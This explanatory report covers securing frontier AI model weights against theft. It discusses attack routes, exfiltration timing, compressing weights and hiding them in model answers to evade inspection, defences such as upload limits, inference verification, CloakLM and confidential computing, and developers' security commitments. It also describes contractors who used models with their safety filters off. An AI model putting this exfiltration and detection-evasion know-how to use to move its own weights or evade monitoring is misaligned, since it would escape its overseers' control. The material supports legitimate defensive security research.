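The simplest reason to worry about inference sites is that they hold many identical copies of the weights, so a thief only has to find the worst-protected one. The developer may not control who enters the building or which other customers use the network. The site also has to accept requests from strangers and send data back, so it can't be kept offline.

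But an inference site only loads one file, runs fixed software and returns answers in a known format. Between releases, no employee has to open the file, edit it or copy it elsewhere. The developer can therefore forbid almost everything else and treat any exception as suspicious. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, agree that this predictability makes the traffic easier to inspect, but add that the servers' workload varies a lot from moment to moment, which could hide an intruder's activity.

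Researchers cannot work under such rules. They write new code every day, run it on the weights, train variants and examine the numbers inside the model. Software that blocked unusual behaviour would block much of their research. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can do whatever the researcher can, and the intruder's activity may look no different from the researcher's.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the cost. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers use the weights only through software that offers a few simple operations and no way to copy the file. This works well for common tasks, but less well for researchers trying something new.

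A development site is also the more valuable target, because an intruder there may find the next model months before its release, along with the code and notes that explain how to improve on it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect this difference in value to grow. They argue that once AI systems automate much of AI research, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from work inside the company and less from serving customers. The best models might then spend much of their useful life at development sites.

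For a company with ordinary security, the development site is probably harder to defend than the inference site, because many people there legitimately need a lot of freedom. Against the most capable states, the inference site may be harder to defend, because it must stay connected to the internet to serve customers. A company can disconnect its development site, though doing so is very inconvenient. Under RAND's benchmark for SL5, the highest security level, weights stay on a completely isolated network "except for production use". RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that serving customers at that level would require further research.

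The *SL5 Standard*, a first draft from a non-profit task force, describes a possible design for an isolated development site. The site's network has no outside connections and is used for training, testing and the company's own use of its models. It includes "weight enclaves", zones that contain as little software as possible and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Research experiments carried out by AI models run elsewhere on the network, away from the weights. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit may make it infeasible to spread a training run over several data centres.

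### The routes to the file

RAND found 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with equipment and armed break-ins. The vast majority have worked against real targets, though most of those targets were not AI companies.

RAND asked experts to estimate how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each of 38 methods in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for amateurs, professional criminals and insiders but feasible for state-backed groups. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore never have considered them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and human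 spies, where less evidence is public.

Strong protection against one category of attack does little against another. A company that fixes every software flaw can still lose its weights to a bribed technician or through a forgotten backup. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Any one layer should stop the thief if the others fail.

The main threats also depend on the site. Bribery, blackmail and stolen credentials matter most where many employees have broad access, usually at development sites, while physical tampering and attacks from neighbouring machines matter most where somebody else runs the building. Inference sites also face attacks through the model's public interface. Brown and colleagues cite work that recovered the exact final layer of a model just by querying it. That layer is a tiny part of a large model, and nobody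 has publicly recovered a whole frontier model this way.

### How long it takes to copy a model

However thieves reach the weights, they must get the file out of the data centre. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that they can do this only by physically carrying it out or sending it over the centre's internet connection.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, copying it takes

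8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000,000 bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

Transferring a one-terabyte copy of the weights at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The table also includes a heavily compressed copy, a training pipeline of about 50,000 lines and a two-page description of an algorithmic insight.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
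|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
| Weights compressed to 1 bit per parameter | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 35 hours |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Written insight | 5 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.005 seconds |

An upload limit caps how much data may leave a secured network in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt proposed it for AI developers in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Weights are much larger than most data that companies want to protect, such as emails or source code, so a limit can make stealing them take months.

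Greenblatt points out that the limit should hold even when a thief controls every server in the data centre, provided that separate, simple equipment enforces it at the edge. A slow transfer also gives the security team more time to notice the theft.

The cap on uploads has to be very tight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares upload limits with a proposal to slow the links between chips, which is meant to stop countries from secretly joining them into one large training system. A ten-hour delay for each exchange of data might be enough to discourage that kind of training, but it would clearly not protect weights, because a thief needs to copy the file only once.

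### Why answers to customers get in the way

A development site can have a tight cap on outbound network traffic because little data has to leave that way. Test results and written reports are small, and staff can move large files between buildings on encrypted drives.

An inference site has to send out answers all day. Brown and colleagues assume that a popular service has 100 million daily users, who each receive an average of ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. Together they receive three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. To make stealing that model take a year, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at 2.7 gigabytes a day, enough for about 90,000 users. If the thief were stealing the compressed copy, the cap would have to be 342 megabytes a day, enough for about 11,000 users.

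Spreading users over many sites reduces the traffic from each site, but a thief inside several sites could take a different part of the weights file from each. Images and sound add far more traffic than text. The developer can reduce the traffic by compressing answers before sending them. It can also keep the language model on different servers from the software that produces images or speech, so that only text needs to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

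Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that the data a company normally sends out is comparable in size to the weights of its most capable model, and says that limiting outgoing data as a defense depends on this. If so, a thief can't take the weights quickly without using much of the capacity meant for customers, who would notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

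Upload limits can make weights much safer while leaving a company's methods as exposed as before. An insight may fit in a few kilobytes, so a cap that allows even one long answer through also allows the insight through.

### Compression and the time to theft

The calculation assumes that the thief wants an exact copy. Brown and colleagues tested whether a much smaller, damaged copy would be enough. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can accept one that works badly at first and repair it with further training.

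The researchers compressed two small Qwen models, repaired them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

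The smaller model lost little performance at 14-fold compression. Repairing it took a billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion for its original training. At 11-fold compression, the larger model lost half of its margin over guessing, but the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, so more might have helped.

They then estimated how long a theft from an inference server would take. In their scenario, the thief already controls the server and the developer inspects everything that leaves, so the thief has to hide the data inside ordinary answers to accounts it controls. The time is

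days = compressed size of the weights / (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share that can hide data)

The model in the estimate resembles GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 3.6 terabytes. The table uses the assumptions most favourable to the thief: 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the data available for hiding, and 32-fold compression.

| What users receive | Without compression | With compression |
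|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and half an hour of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output a server sends has an even greater effect than compression on how quickly model weights can be stolen. Theft is 51 times faster when the server sends images as well as text, which is a good reason to keep the language model on different servers from those that generate images.

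A thief's chance of success depends on how good the developer is at detecting theft. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, at which a 188-day theft would succeed 83% of the time. With a 1% daily chance, it would succeed only 15% of the time. The estimate keeps the daily chance constant, although a thief running 200,000 accounts would probably be easier to catch than one running a few.

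The claim that compression cuts the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days is plausible, but the evidence for large models is limited. The researchers found that larger models seem easier to compress, and suggest that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for Llama-3-70B. They base this on how close the compressed weights were to the originals and did not test whether the model still gave good answers. At 32-fold compression, the thief might get a noticeably worse model. Even so, a developer that bases its upload limit on the uncompressed file size is taking an unnecessary risk.

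Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. One, training a model to be harder to compress, raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. Another, regularly rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, should stop a thief from combining fragments taken at different times. They found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer, but undoing it for a whole model was much harder.

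Their third defence, a watermark, was the most promising. It hides a short code in the weights that records when and where the developer installed that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training, but the researchers did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately. A watermark can show which site a stolen copy came from if the developer can examine the file, though it does not prevent theft. The developer is likely to get access to the file if someone posts the weights online, as happened with Mistral's watermarked model, but unlikely to if an intelligence service keeps them to itself.

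### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also make it harder to hide data in a model's answers by having a second server repeat the first one's work, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) do in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness is determined by a starting number called a seed. A second server with the same weights, request and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. In practice it sometimes picks a different one, because chips round numbers slightly differently. The researchers measured how large these rounding differences are. If a token differs by more than rounding would explain, the server may be hiding data or may have a bug.

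A thief trying to avoid detection can hide data only in the few places where more than one token would pass the check. On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models tested, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity available for hidden data and made theft over 200 times slower. For a one-terabyte model at a site that sends out about a terabyte a day, the minimum time needed to steal the weights rises from about one day to over 200 days.

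If stealing a terabyte of weights took 200 days, many thefts would be pointless. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the thief might by then be able to download something as good. But compression weakens this protection. If the terabyte holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each and the thief reduces them to 1 bit each, the transfer would take only 25 days, and the model would still be new. The developer therefore needs other defences too, such as an upload limit.

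Checking an answer takes less server time than generating it, because the second server can process the finished answer all at once instead of writing it token by token, typically with three to ten times the throughput. The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. At a million checks a day, the lower rate would produce 100 false alarms and the higher one up to 10,000.

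The method also assumes that the thief does not control the second server. Rinberg and colleagues propose isolating that server and running it on different hardware and software, which is easier because it never has to respond quickly to customers. The method covers only data hidden in answers, so it would not stop a technician from taking the weights out on a drive.

### Disguising the weights in memory

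Someone who runs or shares the data centre may be able to read a chip's memory directly, without touching the developer's software. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for this case. Standard software for running models stores the weights in large, continuous blocks and in a predictable order, for convenience and speed. An intruder who captures the raw memory contents can therefore work out where each part of the model begins and ends.

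CloakLM scatters the weights across the memory and periodically moves them. The developer's software keeps a map so it can still find them. CloakLM also fills the idle capacity of the link between the main processor and the AI chip with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy the memory over that link.

The researchers tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 90% of the memory they examined was in continuous blocks with standard software, compared with less than 3% with CloakLM. In a test based on a published attack, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was on. Rearranging the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and doing it once every 1,000 steps did not measurably slow the model's answers.

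These results are encouraging but narrow. The scattered pieces are still unencrypted, so CloakLM's security depends on how hard it is to put them back in order. The test tried different arrangements, and a thief with a better method and more than eight hours might succeed. The researchers simulated a second attack, which requires special equipment. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible. They assume that the developer's operating system and serving software are secure, since an intruder who controlled those could read the map.

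### Encrypted processing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip must decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that step as well. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor and the AI chip set up an enclave, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read, including the cloud provider's own software.
2. The hardware sends the developer a signed statement of which software is running in the enclave. This is called attestation.
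3. The developer checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answers before they leave.

This addresses one of the main worries about inference sites, because it lets a developer use rented machines without trusting everyone who administers them. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw it as the next important step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. It suits inference better than research because one fixed program is easy to approve, whereas a researcher's program may change several times a day. Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts focus mainly on inference, although training systems hold equally sensitive material.

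The protection has several known gaps. Nvidia's chips restrict access to their main memory but do not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the model too much. Jain and colleagues say that someone with physical access and the right equipment might therefore still read the weights. Makers of commercial chips generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the separation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the security of the main processor next to them. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the AI chip too.

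Nvidia's largest enclave covers only one rack of chips, and the network between racks lies outside it. In a larger system, a single machine without confidential computing can break the protection. Confidential computing also slows answers by about 10% to 20%, which Jain and colleagues give as a reason most inference still runs without it. CloakLM is meant to work alongside it by scattering the weights that the chip leaves unencrypted.

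Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might also get data out through approved software, by combining several operations that are each allowed. Current chips cannot prevent this. The draft standard therefore calls for AI chips that protect their own memory without relying on the main processor and that resist physical tampering. Such features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to request them from chip makers well before they need them.

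Gekker and colleagues think that even improved enclaves may not withstand a determined state, because they rely on dozens of components and a flaw in any one could expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few commands, such as a request for an answer. The hardest part is fitting something as powerful as a modern AI chip into a tamper-resistant case, and they expect a finished product to be several years away. Customers would receive the model's answers, so a competitor could still use them for distillation.

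## How well developers protect their weights today

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The earlier Meta and Mistral leaks involved models that the companies had already shared with outsiders.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that weights are safe, because owners may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. Ladish (2024) points out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most targets named in leaked NSA records never appeared in public disclosures of hacking. If each theft of weights had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts all stayed secret would be 0.8³, or 51%.

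Companies can also miss misuse of their own systems until an outsider tells them, as Google did in Ding's case. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The contractors could access one of these models, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights.

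### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties the company's safeguards, including its protection of weights, to what its models can do, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

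Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It activated the third, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. The policy did not require this protection against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against about ten other groups with comparable resources.

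Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is close to RAND's SL3 but weaker on insiders. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect about a week before the company activated ASL-3, added "sophisticated insiders" to the attackers the standard does not cover. These are people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

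Anthropic's reason, given in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that ASL-3 is mainly about keeping chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of large numbers of people. Such people are more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public model than from stolen weights, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for terrorists but applies much less to a competitor or a government, which could gain a great deal from one corrupt employee.

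Anthropic made a larger change to its policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It also cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is not yet possible and will probably require help from the national security community.

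The table shows what this means for weights under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
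| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects; record and monitor all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 is therefore only a recommendation, and for the most capable models it seems too weak for its stated purpose. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing weights would not help anyone, even groups backed by top-tier states, cause a catastrophe. But a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for those states, and only SL5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations.

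Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise would rarely apply in a close race.

### Weights on other companies' machines

The hardest promise to assess concerns the copies of Claude that run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a partnership with Anthropic that put Claude on Microsoft's cloud as well. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, responded with the following argument:

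1. Anthropic's policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams and does not exempt those of its cloud providers.
2. Claude is available in many of the providers' regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a provider could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for instance by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
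4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights.

To support the last step, Habryka cites one of Anthropic's own papers on protecting models during use. Most of the measures the paper recommends were not standard practice in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. He later told Habryka that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that the cloud providers had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

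The dispute then shifted to who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he asked had assumed that the word meant Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access. He estimated that the exclusion would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people if it also covered everyone at the cloud providers who could access the machines. Karnofsky answered that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. He guessed that others who could log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was not confident.

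That answer weakens Anthropic's defence. If a cloud executive without authorised access is not an insider, the policy did promise protection against a theft the executive organised. Whether Anthropic kept that promise depends on technical controls it has not made public. Habryka has the better reading of the text, but he inferred the state of the data centres from outside and had no evidence of a particular weakness.

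The theft he describes is also unlikely. He put the chance at about 50% that at least one of the three providers had a team capable of it, and at about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. A provider caught stealing from a customer could face criminal charges and lose many other customers. Habryka compares it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which happened even though it was also reckless.

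A technician bribed by a foreign government seems a more realistic threat than an executive at Microsoft. The technician needs no approval from above, and the government would not risk losing cloud customers. Anthropic never promised that its ASL-3 standard would stop a state that targeted the company this way.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Version 3 largely avoids the question because it has developers argue that their security is good enough instead of giving them a list of required controls. Version 3.4 still does not define an insider.

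Foreign data centres raise the same problem, and the host government could also put pressure on the staff or enter the building. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Earlier that month, the Trump administration had said it would rescind a Biden-era rule that was due to take effect within days. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world, including the Emirates, giving the American government a say over where developers put their weights. Government oversight matters here because a theft would also harm people outside the company that chose the site.

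Owning data centres would let a developer decide who enters them. Anthropic is now building its own, and in October 2026 it added their physical security to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. It will have to handle physical security at those sites itself, as Amazon and Google have done at theirs for years.

### What level have companies reached?

Outside estimates have changed little. In February 2024, Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the task force that later drafted the *SL5 Standard*.

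Both estimates are informed guesses by people who want companies to do more, and neither rests on a published audit. Thiergart said that researchers at some companies still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's requirements for SL2 forbid, and this supports her lower estimate. But her estimate is well over a year old, and companies may have improved since. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

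If the estimates are right, most companies could stop ordinary criminals but not even a standard operation by a leading state.

In late April 2026, US senators including Jim Banks sent identical letters to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the letters contained nine questions, with answers due by 20 May. The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of them can reach the weights directly or indirectly. They also asked whether each company could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models and had policies for notifying the government of threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

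The number of people who can copy a company's weights, and the number who could do so without a colleague's approval, are much better measures of how well it protects them than its number of Chinese employees. Companies have a good reason not to publish such details, since attackers would read them too. Anthropic leaves parts of its roadmap out of the public version partly for this reason. An auditor could check the defences without making them public, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

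### Why a company may spend too little

A company whose weights are stolen loses revenue and some of its lead, while the public bears the risk that the thief removes the model's safeguards and uses it in an attack.

Suppose better security would cost $300 million a year and reduce the annual chance of theft by five percentage points. A theft would cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $6 billion. The expected benefits are

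to the company: 0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million
to everyone: 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

The company would turn the investment down, although society as a whole would gain $200 million a year from it.

Competition makes the problem worse. Ladish guesses that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admits he has no well-grounded estimate. A competitor that had the same budget but ignored SL5 could then spend 50% more on everything else. Security also takes up researchers' time. Thiergart thinks the strict compartmentalisation that American government programmes use would reduce AI companies' productivity by more than they could bear.

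Still, a company has strong reasons of its own to protect its weights. They are among its most valuable property, and anyone who steals them can use the model without paying for access. Business customers may also doubt that a company will protect their data if it cannot protect its own model. Ladish expects such incentives to be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5.

Anthropic's experience fits the lower part of that forecast. The company says it put ASL-3 in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that its public policy pushed it to move faster. It then declined to promise SL4 unless its competitors did the same. Regulation would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stronger security among the companies it covered.

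However, money and good incentives are not always enough to prevent theft. Ladish recalls that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and had every reason to protect it. China still obtained many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure suppliers and moving from there into other companies. Weights that a developer sends to several cloud providers are similarly exposed.

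### Plans for SL5

Ladish cites a RAND estimate that some of the research needed for SL5 could take as long as five years. In May 2025, Thiergart said the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, aimed to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about mid-2028. She thought the work needed to be finished in one to two years, because AI as capable as humans might arrive in under two.

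The task force cannot simply copy what governments do. Many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens and would be hard to replace, and security clearances take too long for such a fast-moving industry. Bringing the whole supply chain to the United States would also take too long. Thiergart also doubts that researchers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. She therefore favours making the systems radically simpler, so that attackers have fewer places to break in, and adding other controls to offset the risks from staff and suppliers. She suggests that governments offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

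Anthropic's roadmap describes the company's more recent progress. In May 2026, Anthropic said it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and postponed its research on them by four and a half months to concentrate on ordinary improvements. By October, it had built prototype environments in which its engineers ran real workloads to see how much extreme security would slow them down. It did not publish the result, and had put little work into the physical security that such environments would also need. It now plans to use isolated environments "in the near future" for some systems that answer requests.

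Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues designed a similar check to catch data hidden in answers, but Anthropic says its aim is to make sure nobody has tampered with them.

The dates are the most worrying part of the roadmap. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. But its target date for broadly hardening its internal systems against theft and tampering is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by then. It expects to finish most of its other goals by early 2027, but these include research projects and better monitoring, not SL4. If the early forecast is right, Anthropic could have the models most worth stealing before it has finished protecting them.

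Keeping the strongest model at only a few sites would be quicker than bringing every data centre up to SL5. A developer could guard those sites closely and serve older or smaller models from ordinary cloud data centres. This would leave fewer copies to steal, fewer people near them and no need to trust every provider. But the developer would have less capacity to sell its best product, and customers far from the sites would get slower answers. The model's answers would also still have to leave the sites, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5. The plan is therefore easiest for a model that a company uses mainly for its own research.

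## What theft and secrecy do to a close race

A model that can do AI research is the most tempting one to steal, because the thief can use it to build the next model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine such a theft and its consequences in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. They published it in April 2025 as their best guess about the coming years, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its two main companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, are invented.

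### The theft in AI 2027

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI and has begun to merge its best researchers into one group around DeepCent. Chinese spies already collect OpenBrain's algorithmic insights constantly. They think they can also steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. If they wait for a better model, they may not be able to steal it.

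In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait until February 2027 and then steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. OpenBrain notices the transfer and tells the White House. The US President orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer DeepCent, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from outside networks. The US and China both move military forces around Taiwan.

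By August, DeepCent is only two months behind, but it works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much computing power. At that rate, it falls another month behind for every two that pass. OpenBrain has meanwhile used Agent-2 to build better models that China has not managed to steal. The stolen weights let DeepCent catch up once, but it would need more chips or another theft to keep up. Russia's spies also take OpenBrain's insights, but Russia gains almost nothing because it has no major AI project that could use them.

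The theft also leads the government to demand security clearances at OpenBrain, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears might become whistleblowers. The government eventually wiretaps the staff to catch the last Chinese spy.

### Separate ratings for weights and insights

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a companion paper by one of the scenario's authors, applies RAND's five levels separately to weights and to algorithmic insights. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing them within two months. It reaches that level for insights if it has the same chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than one of the ten most useful kilobytes its researchers produced in the past month. The table gives Dean's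 forecast for OpenBrain.

| Date | Level for weights | Level for insights | Employees with access to key insights | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

Dean expects insights to be much harder to protect than weights, partly because insights are much smaller and many employees know them. He also expects DeepCent to protect its insights better than OpenBrain for part of 2027, because DeepCent will have moved its researchers to one isolated site.

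The forecast assumes that 0.5% of employees with access are leaking, which Dean considers roughly the rate among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently had that chance of leaking, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one leaker. The chance would be 63% for a group of 200 and 39% for a group of 100. Restricting access therefore reduces the risk a lot, but even a small group may include a leaker.

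Dean also used polls from security workshops. In one, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. In another, ten people estimated the chance that a group of 200 carefully chosen researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person. They put it at 51% for an American government project and 32% for a Chinese one. These groups were small, and people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than most.

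Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, objected that the forecast ignores distillation, which he thought would make a moderate difference. He guessed that China would have copied what one of OpenBrain's later models learned in reinforcement learning, and would probably have stolen full weights again. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was a toss-up. They left it out partly because OpenBrain could quickly make another theft harder, and partly because a thief only two or three months behind would gain less from it.

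The objection matters most after July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its best model. Before then, DeepCent cannot buy the answers and would need someone inside OpenBrain to collect them.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that pace from April 2025, the theft that the scenario sets in February 2027 would happen in early 2028. The estimate covers only 2025, so it doesn't show whether progress has sped up since.

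### How knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Whether stopping such a theft makes the world safer depends on what the companies would do without it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

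score = capability − safety

If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. The table shows the risk of disaster, first for two particular pairs of capabilities and then on average over all possible pairs.

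| What the teams know | Safety the leader chooses | Risk at 1.5 against 1.2 | Risk at 1.5 against 0.3 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | Half its capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead, up to 1 | 70% | 0% | 42% |

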